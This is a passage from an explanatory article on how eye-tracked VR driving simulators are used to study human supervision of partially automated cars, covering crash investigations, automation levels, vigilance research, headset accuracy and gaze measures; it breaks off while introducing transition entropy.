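# Eye-tracked driving simulators and what they show about human oversight of automated cars and AI agents

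## What does a person do when supervising an automated car?

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on a motorway, but the person in the driver's seat is still responsible for the result. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes this as a shift from operating the system to supervising it. Researchers in human factors, the field concerned with how people work with machines, study this supervision mostly in driving simulators, recording where drivers look and when they take back control. People now do a similar job with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves, such as editing files or placing orders, and usually need someone to supervise them.

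*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a drive in which supervision failed. At about 9:50 in the evening on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was heading east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, was steering and controlling the speed. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle of three lanes. According to Newsday, a driver who got past the Honda told investigators that its tail lights and hazard lights were not working. The NTSB recorded that one witness changed lanes to the right to avoid the Honda and then saw the Ford hit it. Neither the Ford's driver nor its automation braked or tried to steer around the Honda, CNN (2026) reported, and the Honda's driver died. In findings quoted by Collision Repair Mag, the NTSB attributed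 the crash to the Ford driver's distraction, probably by the car's navigation system, and the distraction to overreliance on the automation.

The Ford's driver had to notice the Honda, decide that the Ford would not deal with it, and brake or change lanes. Noticing the Honda is part of monitoring, which means watching an automated system and its surroundings to notice when the system goes wrong. Braking on sight of the Honda would have been an override, in which a person steps in on their own judgement, without a request or warning from the system.

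In a takeover, by contrast, the driver resumes control after the system issues a request. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a joint document of the standards bodies ISO and SAE International, gives an example. A car drives itself through a motorway traffic jam, reaches a crash scene that it cannot handle, and issues a request to intervene; the person takes the wheel and steers around the wreckage. A lane is blocked here too, but the car detects the problem, whereas in San Antonio the driver had to. Many papers use "takeover" for any return to manual control, so it is worth checking whether the drivers in a given experiment received a request. Researchers can time a driver's response from the moment of the request, but an override has no such starting point.

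Overrides can also make things worse. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Katy, Texas, at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver had overridden the car's assistance system, according to *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026). The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of supervision unless we also know whether the system was wrong each time.

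### What Levels 2 and 3 require of the driver

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). BlueCruise is Level 2, partial automation. The car steers and controls its speed, but SAE International (2021) tells the driver, "You must constantly supervise these support features". In SAE's table of roles, which Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces, the driver takes over all of the driving "whenever required or desired", and the system disengages at once.

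At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives without supervision in set conditions, but the driver must respond to a takeover request. Until then, the driver may do something else, such as read. According to the *Taxonomy and definitions*, the car keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, and if nobody responds for long enough, a back-up function may stop it in its lane. However, if a tyre bursts, the driver should respond to how the car feels.

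These duties differ because a Level 2 feature detects and responds to objects only to a limited extent, while a Level 3 system must do all of the detecting and responding within its set conditions. The document's definition of a system failure excludes brief lapses caused by the design limits of a Level 2 feature. A Level 2 car can therefore drive towards an obstacle with nothing broken and no warning light on. This is a silent failure, an error that produces no warning and that the supervisor must notice unaided.

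SAE's levels describe the role that a design assigns to people, not how they behave. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on is still the driver under SAE's definitions, so finding out what drivers actually do requires observing them.

### Why supervision is difficult

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about chemical plants and flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers who think the operator is unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Both tasks depend on skills that automation stops people from practising. Manual skill decays without use, especially the timing and size of corrections. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong and the process is harder to control than usual, much as a driver who has let the car steer all winter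 might have to take over on an icy bend.

Operators also need to understand the current state of the process, which takes time. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a Level 3 driver has only seconds to understand the situation when taking over.

A company installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the related point that unskilled people cannot monitor because they would not know what to look for. This part of the argument seems weaker for cars than for chemical plants. Bainbridge had in mind computers whose decisions nobody could verify in real time, whereas any licensed driver who sees a car stopped in the lane knows what it means. Drivers more often have trouble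 looking at the right moment.

Bainbridge thought that even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Psychologists call the ability vigilance, and its decline over time the vigilance decrement. The research goes back to Mackworth's studies of radar operators in the 1940s. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, who review the evidence for driving, place most of the decline in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off, so Bainbridge's half hour is not a cliff edge. They also cite an analysis of one automated car on real roads that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. (Their phrase "partially automated driving" covers Levels 1 to 3, which is wider than SAE's usage.)

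In the experiment reported in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people watched for road hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. Electronics360 reported that researchers at Rice University and Texas Tech University tested 60 drivers on a drive of the same length and found that accuracy fell by 7 to 21 per cent. Most of the drivers missed vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions or intruded into their lane.

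The cause of the decline in attention is less settled. McWilliams and Ward favour underload, the idea that the task demands so little that people tire passively or their minds wander. In several of the studies they review, drivers reported a lower workload after automated driving. But participants in the 2018 experiment found monitoring demanding and stressful. The instructions may explain some of this difference, because searching for hazards for 40 minutes is hard work, while sitting in a car that drives itself is easy unless one takes the monitoring duty seriously.

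Automation complacency is a different problem from the vigilance decrement. It means relying on a system and watching it too little because one trusts it more than it deserves. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, reports that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. For example, a driver might type in an address because the car has held its lane perfectly for an hour. The San Antonio crash looks more like complacency than a vigilance decrement, since the NTSB's explanation involves a competing screen and does not mention a long, dull drive. Experiments that forbid other tasks cannot reveal much about complacency, and McWilliams and Ward set out to review only experiments of that kind.

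Researchers often describe an inattentive supervisor as "out of the loop". Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, found that even specialists disagreed about what the loop was, and proposed definitions based on whether the driver physically controls the car and whether the driver monitors the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, and one who only monitors is on the loop, as Level 2 requires. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, even when steering by hand while reading a text message. Merat and colleagues treat these three states as regions of a continuum. Level 3 takes drivers out of the loop by design, though they suspect that in practice some drivers may have to keep monitoring to respond well to a request to take over. They also conceded that there was not yet concrete evidence for the usual claim that automation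 leaves drivers less able to intervene in time.

Their account of monitoring is based on situation awareness, which the psychologist Mica Endsley defined in 1995 as perceiving what is in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. On Interstate 10, this would have meant seeing a dark shape ahead, recognising it as a stationary car, and realising that the Ford was about to reach it. A driver can see the shape without recognising it as a stationary car.

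Trust is also different from reliance. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent, human or machine, to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, in which the person acts on what the system does or the information it gives. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and lack of time. A driver may distrust the car's handling of roadworks and still leave the automation engaged because a child in the back seat needs attention.

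Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what a system can do. Over-reliance is the corresponding behaviour, accepting a system's output or action when it is wrong. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its crew let a faulty navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours. A questionnaire can measure trust, which is an attitude, but reliance has to be observed in what people do, including where they look while supervising.

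### Why researchers record gaze, and why in simulators

The eyes alternate between fixations, when they rest briefly on one place, and saccades, the fast jumps between fixations. People take in visual detail mainly during fixations, so a timed list of fixations shows roughly what a driver had the chance to examine.

The main advantage of such a list is that it covers the whole drive. McWilliams and Ward tabulate 21 experiments on vigilance in automated driving. Eleven recorded eye movements, and nine staged a single critical event, such as an obstacle the car failed to detect. The driver's braking time in such an event is a single measurement that gives no information about the half hour before it. Researchers can also record gaze without asking the driver anything. Questionnaires after a drive depend on memory and cannot show how attention rose and fell, and McWilliams and Ward suspect that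 asking people about their engagement beforehand may change how engaged they are.

Gaze normally comes before action, too. Merat and colleagues describe how drivers look back and forth between a far and a near region of the road and use what they see to steer. A driver who intends to change lanes looks in the mirror first. Gaze resting on a navigation screen can therefore reveal a problem before steering or braking could, but this only helps if someone or something responds. The NTSB found that the Ford's driver-monitoring system missed glances away from the road.

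Gaze cannot establish that a driver understood what they were looking at. Bainbridge noted that plants made operators write down instrument readings to keep them attentive, but that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, drivers sometimes look straight at a hazard and do nothing. Looking away from the road for a long time is fairly good evidence that a driver is not monitoring, while looking at the road is much weaker evidence that they are.

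Researchers use simulators because it would be unethical to park an unlit car on a motorway to test whether drivers brake, and no two drivers would meet it in the same traffic. In a simulator, every participant can meet the same stopped car at the same point after the same forty uneventful minutes, and researchers can schedule an event that a real driver might encounter once in years. Of the 21 experiments in McWilliams and Ward's table, 19 took place in simulators. Consumer VR headsets used with gaming wheels have since made the method practical for small laboratories.

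Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so participants in simulator studies face only failures that an experimenter thought of. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, add that drivers' takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

People in software have recently taken an interest in Bainbridge's paper. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog essay, applies it to office work in which AI agents do the job and a human operator monitors them and can intervene if something goes wrong. This is nominally close to the Level 2 driver's duty. But an agent's mistake may be in one line of code or an order for the wrong part, and spotting it there takes more knowledge than spotting a stopped car. Can records of where people look and when they intervene still show whether they attend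 to an agent's output, check it, or trust it too much?

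## How does a low-cost VR driving simulator record gaze and control?

The most realistic driving simulators put a car cabin inside a room of projection screens. They cost around 300,000 US dollars, so mostly industrial and national laboratories own them. *DReyeVR* (Silvera, Biswas and Admoni, 2022) describes a substitute that uses open-source software and less than 5,000 dollars of hardware. The driver sits in an arcade seat with a Logitech gaming wheel and pedals, and wears an HTC Vive Pro Eye, a virtual reality (VR) headset with a built-in eye tracker.

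DReyeVR extends CARLA, a simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine and is used to develop self-driving software. CARLA lacked mirrors, a speedometer and engine noise because self-driving software doesn't need them. Silvera and colleagues added all three, along with road signs that direct the driver. The mirrors let researchers study whether drivers check them before changing lanes. CARLA already let researchers script the traffic, and in one planned experiment a pedestrian steps out from between two parked cars just after a busy junction.

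CARLA's autopilot can also drive the participant's car. According to DReyeVR's usage guide, pressing 3 on the keyboard hands the car to the autopilot and pressing 1 returns it to the human. These controls are rather basic for research on supervision, so a laboratory would probably have to program its own takeover requests and overrides by braking or steering. This is feasible because a script can also switch the autopilot on and off.

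### From an eye movement to a row of data

Each session starts with calibration. The headset guides the wearer through fitting it and adjusting its lenses, then shows five dots to look at. DReyeVR's installation guide recommends recalibrating for every participant. Schuetz and Fiehler (2022), in *Eye Tracking in Virtual Reality*, noted that the calibration procedure reports only success or failure, not how far off the measured gaze is. They wrote their own check, in which people looked at targets in known positions. Without such a check, a researcher cannot tell whether someone is looking at the verge or is looking at the road with a poor calibration.

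The tracker then outputs a ray for each eye, with a starting point and a direction, and a third ray that combines the two. The directions are relative to the headset, so a driver whose eyes point straight ahead has the same recorded gaze direction whether they face the road or the passenger seat. The software therefore also needs the head pose (the headset's position and orientation), which the Vive system tracks using two base stations in the room.

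Suppose **e** is the position of the eye within the headset and **g** is the gaze direction relative to the headset. Let **h** be the headset's position in the virtual world, and R the rotation that describes which way it faces. The driver's line of sight then consists of the points

**p**(t) = **h** + R**e** + tR**g**, for t > 0.

If the head turns 30 degrees left towards a mirror and the eyes turn another 10 degrees left, the gaze is 40 degrees left of straight ahead. The headset travels with the virtual car, so **h** and R also have to include the car's position and heading.

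In the next step, called ray casting, the game engine follows the line outwards (increasing t) until it meets a surface, then returns the point and the object it hit. Because the simulator stores every object's position, researchers don't have to work out separately what the driver was looking at, as they would with video from a real road.

Ray casting also works with an ordinary monitor instead of a headset. In *Eye movements while cycling in GTA V* (2018), Bazilinskyy, Heisterkamp and colleagues used it in a commercial video game, with an eye tracker attached to the monitor. The tracker gave the gaze position on the screen as two numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers read the game camera's transformation matrix from the computer's memory, applied it in reverse to turn the screen position into a direction, and cast a ray from the camera in that direction. The 27 participants were cycling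 with a game controller, but the geometry would be the same in a car.

A basic ray cast stops at the first surface it hits, so if the driver looks at a lorry in the mirror, it records the mirror unless the software also follows the reflection. Recording only the mirror is enough to count mirror checks, but not to identify which vehicle the driver was checking.

DReyeVR records gaze, head pose, steering, pedals and turn signals at every tick, or update, of the simulation. CARLA's recorder saves what the other vehicles and pedestrians are doing, so all the data share one timeline. If the gaze and pedal logs came from separate programs whose clocks differed by half a second, a driver who saw a hazard and then braked might appear to have braked first.

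The table below shows what one row could contain. The values are invented, but the fields come from DReyeVR's project page and *Frequently Asked Questions*. In this example, the autopilot is driving and a pedestrian is crossing the road 50 metres ahead.

| Field | Invented value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation time | 1,204.35 s | Time since the drive began |
| Eye-tracker time | 1,187,412 ms | The tracker's own clock |
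| Combined gaze direction (forward, right, up) | 0.999, −0.035, −0.009 | 2° left and 0.5° down, relative to the headset |
| Pupil diameter (left, right) | 3.6 mm, 3.5 mm | Varies with light and mental effort |
| Eye openness (left, right) | 0.9, 0.9 | 1 is fully open |
| Head rotation | 0°, 0°, 0° | Head level and facing straight ahead |
| Point hit by the gaze ray | 50 m ahead, 1.7 m left, 0.8 m above the road | The log would use the map's coordinates |
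| Object hit | Pedestrian | What the ray cast returned |
| Steering, accelerator, brake | 0, 0, 0 | No input from the driver |

At the tracker's full rate of 120 samples a second, a 40-minute drive would produce 288,000 gaze samples. DReyeVR stores its log in a binary format and includes tools that convert it into text and then into tables for analysis in Python.

It can also replay a drive, including the driver's head movements and gaze, and save an exact image of each frame. Saving the images is slow, so researchers do it after the drive. Replay also helps them answer questions that come up later. For example, if several participants hit the same cyclist, researchers can check whether the gaze ray ever reached that cyclist.

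### How far off can the gaze be?

The entry "pedestrian" in the table is less certain than it looks. At a distance d, an angular error θ shifts the measured gaze point sideways by d × tan θ, so an error of one degree at 50 metres shifts it by about 0.87 metres. A pedestrian is only about half a metre wide, so the driver might have been looking at something beside them instead.

If a driver looks at the middle of a pedestrian more than about 14 metres away, a sideways error of one degree moves the recorded gaze ray off the body. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in one second. For a car 1.8 metres wide seen from behind, the limit is about 50 metres. *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation*, a study of people moving through a virtual arena, estimates that the Vive Pro Eye's gaze error was up to 23 centimetres for a point on the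 ground 5 metres away and up to 67 centimetres at 15 metres.

Vertical errors matter even more when the driver is looking at the road surface. A driver whose eyes are 1.2 metres above the ground looks only 1.4 degrees below the horizontal to see a spot 50 metres ahead. If the measured gaze is one degree too high, the ray hits the road 183 metres ahead. If it is one degree too low, the ray hits at 29 metres. Such data are therefore a poor basis for calculating how far ahead someone was looking.

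Even a perfect tracker would leave some uncertainty about what a driver is looking at, because sharp vision covers an area. *Eye Gaze for Intelligent Driving* (Biswas, 2024) puts foveal vision, the sharp centre of the visual field, at about two degrees across. At 50 metres this covers 1.75 metres, enough to include both a pedestrian and a lamp post next to them.

Drivers also notice things in their peripheral vision. In an experiment on DReyeVR, Biswas had people drive through a virtual city and respond to red spheres that appeared there. They did worse with spheres higher in the visual field and during the first second after their gaze moved. So a driver may have seen a pedestrian even if the gaze ray never hit them.

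Larger and closer targets are much easier for the tracker to identify. A navigation screen 30 centimetres wide, seen from 70 centimetres away, covers about 24 degrees of the driver's view. Even a mediocre tracker can tell whether the driver is looking at that screen or at the road, the distinction that mattered in the San Antonio crash. The data are therefore better suited to showing whether a driver was watching the road than which distant object they were watching.

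### Accuracy, delay and data loss in practice

HTC states an accuracy of 0.5 to 1.1 degrees for the Vive Pro Eye. Schuetz and Fiehler tested 18 people in ten sessions each and found a mean error of 1.08 degrees, just inside that range. That mean excludes fixations with errors of 5 degrees or more, 86 per cent of which came from people wearing glasses. Even after the exclusions, glasses wearers had significantly larger errors than the others. A laboratory that turned away people with glasses would get more accurate gaze data, but from a less representative group of drivers.

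Other tests of the same headset have found worse performance. Schuetz and Fiehler cite a mean error of 4.16 degrees from an earlier study by Sipatchin and colleagues, which covered a wider part of the visual field. That study, *Eye-Tracking for Clinical Ophthalmology with Virtual Reality (VR)*, also found that data loss doubled when people moved their heads, as drivers often do.

*Eye Tracking Signal Quality Evaluation* (Chernysh, Shahriar and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison. Thirty people performed the same tasks on three headsets with their heads on a chin rest. The table shows results from the first block of the main task, except the last row, which comes from a task where participants closed their eyes on command.

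| Measure | Meta Quest Pro | HTC Vive Pro Eye | HTC Vive Focus Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error of the median participant | 1.04° | 1.50° | 2.41° |
| Error at the centre of view | 0.71° | 0.55° | 1.52° |
| Error 20–25° from the centre | 1.18° | 2.05° | 2.86° |
| Error that covers 95% of measurements for 95% of people | 6.71° | 8.02° | 8.37° |
| Samples lost (median) | 1.3% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Eye closures that the headset marked as invalid data | 0 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 148 of 149 |

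The 8-degree error in the fourth row amounts to 7 metres at a distance of 50 metres, or about two lanes. Most measurements are much more accurate, but a researcher who relies on the average error will sometimes assign a glance to the wrong vehicle. Errors also grow away from the centre of view, so a quick glance at a mirror without turning the head is measured less reliably than a look at the road ahead.

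Darker scenes may also make gaze tracking less accurate. In a later block with a darker background, the Vive Pro Eye's error rose by about 0.7 degrees on average, with increases for 26 of the 30 participants. Their pupils had widened, but those whose pupils widened most did not have the largest increases in error, and Chernysh and colleagues leave the cause open. A simulated night drive could have the same problem, so the accuracy check is worth repeating in the dark scene.

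Drivers also move around, and looking over a shoulder can easily make the headset slip on the face. *Evaluation of Eye Tracking Signal Quality for Virtual Reality Applications* (2024), a study of the Quest Pro with 78 people, found that such slipping could have a considerable effect on tracking. A check done at the start of a drive won't catch errors that begin halfway through.

Even a small percentage of missing samples can be a problem if they are lost all at once. The Quest Pro once paused for 6.04 seconds, long enough for a car at 110 km/h to travel about 185 metres. The Focus Vision lost more samples in total, but usually one at a time, which does little harm to a record of where someone looked.

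Lost data can also look valid. Schuetz and Fiehler's software repeated the last valid sample when it had no new one, and in 17 per cent of their trials roughly two thirds of the samples were repeats. An analyst who missed this might think the gaze had been unusually steady. When participants closed their eyes, the Quest Pro kept marking the data as valid while the recorded gaze drifted by almost 10 degrees, usually downwards. In a study of long automated drives, a driver who was falling asleep might therefore be recorded as looking at the dashboard. Chernysh and colleagues recommend testing for both faults by looking for repeated timestamps and asking participants to close their eyes.

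The delay is easier to handle. In *A Comparison of Eye Tracking Latencies Among Several Commercial Head-Mounted Displays*, Stein, Niehorster and colleagues (2021) placed electrodes beside people's eyes to detect eye movements almost instantly, and compared this signal with the headset's output. Data from the Vive Pro Eye arrived about 50 milliseconds late. Changing the picture in response to an eye movement took about 80 milliseconds in total.

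A takeover takes much longer than the gaze delay, and an analyst can correct for a constant delay by shifting the gaze data in time. But an uncorrected ray cast combines an old gaze direction with the current scene. A car crossing at 15 metres a second moves 75 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, so the ray may pass behind it even though the driver was looking at it. The delay is a bigger problem for experiments that change the scene depending on where the driver looks, such as those that make a hazard appear while the driver is glancing away from the road.

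### Newer headsets and other simulators

In 2024 Biswas described DReyeVR as actively maintained, but it depends on old software. The installation guide calls for CARLA 0.9.13, a particular version of Unreal Engine 4.26 and old versions of HTC's eye-tracking software, because later versions cause crashes. Eye tracking works only on Windows. A laboratory starting today would probably do best to keep one computer for the simulator and avoid updating its software.

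*TRAVERSE* (2024), which presents a rival simulator, criticises DReyeVR for a low frame rate that makes the car hard to control and sometimes causes discomfort. A rival has an interest in finding faults, but DReyeVR's own documentation makes this one plausible. The mirrors need a lot of computing power, according to the project page, and the installation guide includes advice to lower the graphics quality for a higher frame rate.

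DReyeVR's eye tracking is written for the Vive Pro Eye, which came out in 2019. The code is modular enough to support another headset if someone writes the connection and the manufacturer makes the data available. *Measuring eye-tracking accuracy and its impact on usability in apple vision pro* (2024) reports that Apple did not give developers access to raw gaze data from the Vision Pro. Varjo's *Eye tracking* documentation says that its headsets provide a single combined gaze ray through the standard interface in Unreal, and lists pupil data and separate data for each eye as later additions. The combined ray is enough for ray casting but not for research that uses pupil size to estimate mental effort. A newer headset is also not always more accurate, as the results for the Focus Vision show.

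TRAVERSE, another simulator, combines the Unity game engine with the traffic simulator SUMO. WestDrive X LoopAR is an open Unity project designed around takeover requests, so it is closer to what researchers of automated driving need. GTA V has a detailed city full of traffic for the price of a game, but its publisher allows only non-commercial, single-player modifications. CARLA can also run on an ordinary screen, with software that estimates gaze from video of the driver's face. The driver can then see and pick up a real phone, which a VR headset would hide, but the screen gives a narrower field of view than the headset.

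DReyeVR's main advantage is probably that it is built on CARLA, a simulator that developers also use to train and test self-driving software. Researchers can therefore put a human in the same virtual streets as automated drivers.

### Gaze datasets and their use in training driving models

Few laboratories have published large gaze datasets from people who were driving. *AEGIS* (2025) identifies DR(eye)VE as the only large dataset recorded on real roads. Several later projects showed DR(eye)VE's videos to experienced drivers and asked them to imagine they were driving. This is cheap, but a viewer who cannot steer has less reason to look where the car is about to go.

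The AEGIS dataset is presented as the first large one from a VR driving simulator. Its set-up is much like DReyeVR's, with CARLA, a Vive Pro Eye and a Logitech wheel and pedals. Participants drove manually, so the data show how people look around when they are in control. Someone supervising a Level 2 car does not need to look at the road to steer, and may well look around differently. Studies of monitoring therefore still need recordings from automated drives.

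Biswas collected a rarer kind of data, on what drivers were aware of. Participants drove in DReyeVR and pressed buttons, from which Biswas inferred whether they were aware of each road user. The dataset combines these labels with gaze, driving actions and the state of the simulated world. Biswas used it to train a model that predicts a driver's awareness of each road user from their recent gaze and the scene around them. Awareness labels address a weakness of ordinary gaze data, which may show the gaze ray hitting a cyclist the driver never noticed.

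Gaze data can also help train self-driving software. In imitation learning, a model learns to drive by copying recorded human driving, but it may link the driver's actions to the wrong causes. For example, if drivers in the recordings often brake for pedestrians near bus stops, the model might learn to brake for bus stops and fail to brake for pedestrians elsewhere. Researchers call this causal confusion. Biswas added drivers' gaze as a second training signal, reasoning that people tend to look at what causes them to act, and reported that this can reduce the confusion.

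It is debatable how much a car's software should learn from human attention, since the car's cameras, unlike a person, can watch in every direction at once. Biswas treats gaze as a useful starting assumption about what matters in a scene. The gaze data still needs some filtering, because a driver waiting at a red light may look at things unrelated to driving.

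## How is a gaze recording turned into a measure of monitoring?

Researchers usually group the gaze samples from a drive into fixations, assign each fixation to an area of interest (a region or object such as a mirror or a pedestrian), and then count or time the fixations in each area. Each step involves choices that affect the result, so two laboratories could draw different conclusions from the same recording.

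### From samples to fixations

Most software identifies fixations with either a velocity rule or a dispersion rule. A velocity rule counts a sample as part of a fixation if the gaze is moving more slowly than some threshold, such as the 30 degrees a second in *The impact of presentation modes on mental rotation processing*. Saccades can reach 500 degrees a second and typically last less than a tenth of a second (Stokanović, Sodnik and Miljković, 2025, *From Raw Gaze to Meaningful Features*). A dispersion rule counts a run of samples as a fixation if they stay close together for long enough, for example within 1 degree for a quarter of a second.

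A fixed velocity threshold works poorly with a noisy tracker. At 120 samples a second, random jitter of 0.3 degrees between samples looks like movement at 36 degrees a second. Stokanović and colleagues therefore derived the threshold from the data. They started at 200 degrees a second, calculated the mean and standard deviation of the speeds of all slower samples, set a new threshold several standard deviations above that mean, and repeated this until the threshold settled.

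Llanes-Jurado, Marín-Morales and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Calibration of an Eye-Tracking Fixation Identification Algorithm*, tuned a dispersion rule for the Vive Pro Eye, the headset that DReyeVR uses. They had 57 people look at numbered squares that lit up one after another. Nobody knows the true number of fixations in such a recording, so they looked for settings at which small changes made little difference, and chose 1 degree and 0.25 seconds. The rule assigned 68 per cent of the samples to fixations with these settings, compared with 90 per cent at 1.6 degrees and 0.1 seconds. The average fixation length rose from 0.65 seconds with a threshold of 0.5 degrees to 1.5 seconds with one of 1.5 degrees. Average fixation lengths from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same rule and settings.

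People make three or four fixations a second, according to *Strategies for enhancing automatic fixation detection in head-mounted eye tracking* (Drews and Dierkes, 2024), so a minimum fixation duration of 0.25 seconds probably discards many real ones, including quick looks at a mirror.

Llanes-Jurado and colleagues also obtained only about 45 samples a second from a tracker rated at 120, because their software collected gaze data no faster than it drew the scene. At that rate, a 50-millisecond saccade produces two or three samples, which is very little data for a velocity rule. A driving simulator with heavy graphics could easily have the same problem.

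When people turn their heads while looking at something, their eyes rotate the other way to stay on it, at up to 800 degrees a second. A velocity rule applied to the eyes' movement within the head would record this as a saccade, although the person never looked away. For eye-tracking glasses, Drews and Dierkes estimate the head's movement from the scene video and subtract it. This is easier in VR, where the headset's pose is known and the software can apply the rule to the gaze direction in the virtual world.

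The car's movement also changes the direction of gaze. Suppose a driver at 50 km/h keeps looking at a road sign 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side. In a quarter of a second the direction of the sign changes by about 1.8 degrees, so a 1-degree dispersion rule applied to gaze direction would split one steady look into pieces. A velocity rule would keep it whole, because the gaze is turning at only 7 degrees a second. *Neurobehavioural signatures in race car driving* argues that the usual definitions of fixations and saccades do not apply when a moving head follows a point on a moving road.

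For many purposes, researchers can avoid the problem by timing glances instead. A glance is an unbroken period of looking within one area of interest, however the eyes move inside it. The length of a driver's glance at the navigation screen doesn't depend on how many fixations the software finds there.

### From fixations to areas of interest

In a simulator, ray casting returns the object the gaze hit. The game engine detects the hit through a collider, an invisible shape attached to the object. Researchers can make the collider larger than the object to allow for tracking error. Adding one degree on each side of a pedestrian 50 metres away turns a target half a metre wide into one more than two metres wide. But the larger collider may also cover a cyclist next to the pedestrian, and the researcher then has to decide which of them to count the fixation toward.

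A gaze can be matched to the correct object and still be misinterpreted. *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* (Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues, 2021) describes a driver who is about to go straight across a junction and looks right, where their gaze happens to land on a cyclist riding away. Coding the glance by direction would record a look to the right, perhaps as "eyes off the road". Coding it by target would record "cyclist", although the cyclist no longer matters to this driver. Ahlström and colleagues prefer to code it by purpose, which was probably to check for traffic from the right.

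Coding by purpose also lets an analyst record a check that a driver should have made but did not. But someone has to judge the purpose, usually by hand. A simulator makes this easier because researchers know the route and traffic in advance and can specify where a driver needs to look before entering each junction. They still have to decide how much looking is enough, and Ahlström and colleagues know of no straightforward way to do that.

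### What the common measures can and cannot show

The share of gaze on the road centre is the percentage of gaze that falls within a region straight ahead, usually calculated over a moving window of time. Researchers take a high share to mean that the driver is attending to the road, but a driver who stares ahead while thinking about something else also has a high share. An attentive driver may have a low share when checking the mirrors or looking along a bend, where the road is no longer straight ahead.

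Off-road glances are a more direct measure of distraction. Researchers count and time them, often with a limit of two seconds. The limit goes back to the 100-Car study, which recorded people's everyday driving. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) found that glances away from the road totalling more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash compared with normal driving. The total covered a period of about six seconds, so several quick looks at a phone could exceed the limit. Brief glances to scan the surroundings reduced the risk, which is a good reason not to count mirror checks as distraction.

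The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, adopted a similar figure in its 2013 voluntary guidelines for devices built into cars. According to FenderBender's *NHTSA Releases Guidelines to Minimize Distracted Driving* (2013), a task should take the driver's eyes off the road for no more than two seconds at a time and twelve seconds in total. This criterion differs from the one in the 100-Car study. A driver who looks at a screen for 1.5 seconds, at the road for half a second and at the screen for another 1.5 seconds stays within the two-second limit for each glance, but the glances total three seconds.

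The twelve-second limit has a weaker basis. NHTSA used radio tuning as its reference for an acceptable task, and NHTSA (2013) lists the objection that the agency had not shown longer tasks to be less safe. The 100-Car evidence came from people driving manually, so it is unclear whether two seconds is the right limit for someone supervising a Level 2 car.

Time to first fixation is the time from when a hazard becomes visible to when the driver's gaze first rests on it. A short time suggests that the driver was scanning well, but they may have already been looking at that spot. A long time may mean that the driver noticed the hazard in peripheral vision and did not need to look at it directly. Drivers who never look at the hazard have no time to record, and leaving them out makes the group seem quicker than it was. Researchers therefore need to report how many there were, or use statistical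 methods that count them as not having looked by the time the hazard passed.

Researchers usually measure mirror checks by counting glances or fixations on each mirror. Frequent checks suggest that a driver knows what is behind and beside the car. But the number of checks also depends on the traffic and the route, because a driver about to change lanes has more reason to look than one staying in the same lane.

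Pupil diameter tends to increase with mental effort, so researchers use it to estimate how hard a driver is working. But pupils also respond to light, so a driver's pupils will widen a moment after looking from a bright sky to a dark dashboard, even if reading the dashboard takes no effort. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing moments when the scene was equally bright, which is far easier in a headset than in a real car.

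### Gaze entropy

The measures so far concern particular places. Gaze entropy describes the overall pattern, in bits. Stationary entropy measures how widely gaze is spread over the areas of interest:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of gaze in area i. If all the gaze is in one area, H is 0. With four areas, H reaches its maximum of 2 bits when each has an equal share. The table below shows three invented drivers.

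| Driver | Road | Mirrors | Speedometer | Phone | Stationary entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| B | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 bits |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 bits |

For driver A, each area contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits. For driver B, the road contributes 0.85 × 0.234 = 0.20 bits, and each of the other three areas contributes 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.22 bits.

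B mostly watches the road and C mostly watches a phone, but they have the same entropy because the formula doesn't depend on which area is which. A's value of 2 bits is no better as a sign of monitoring, since A looks at the phone a quarter of the time. If A's four areas were the road ahead, the road to the left, the road to the right and the mirrors, the same 2 bits could describe a careful driver approaching a junction.

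Transition entropy measures how unpredictable the next area is, given the current one:

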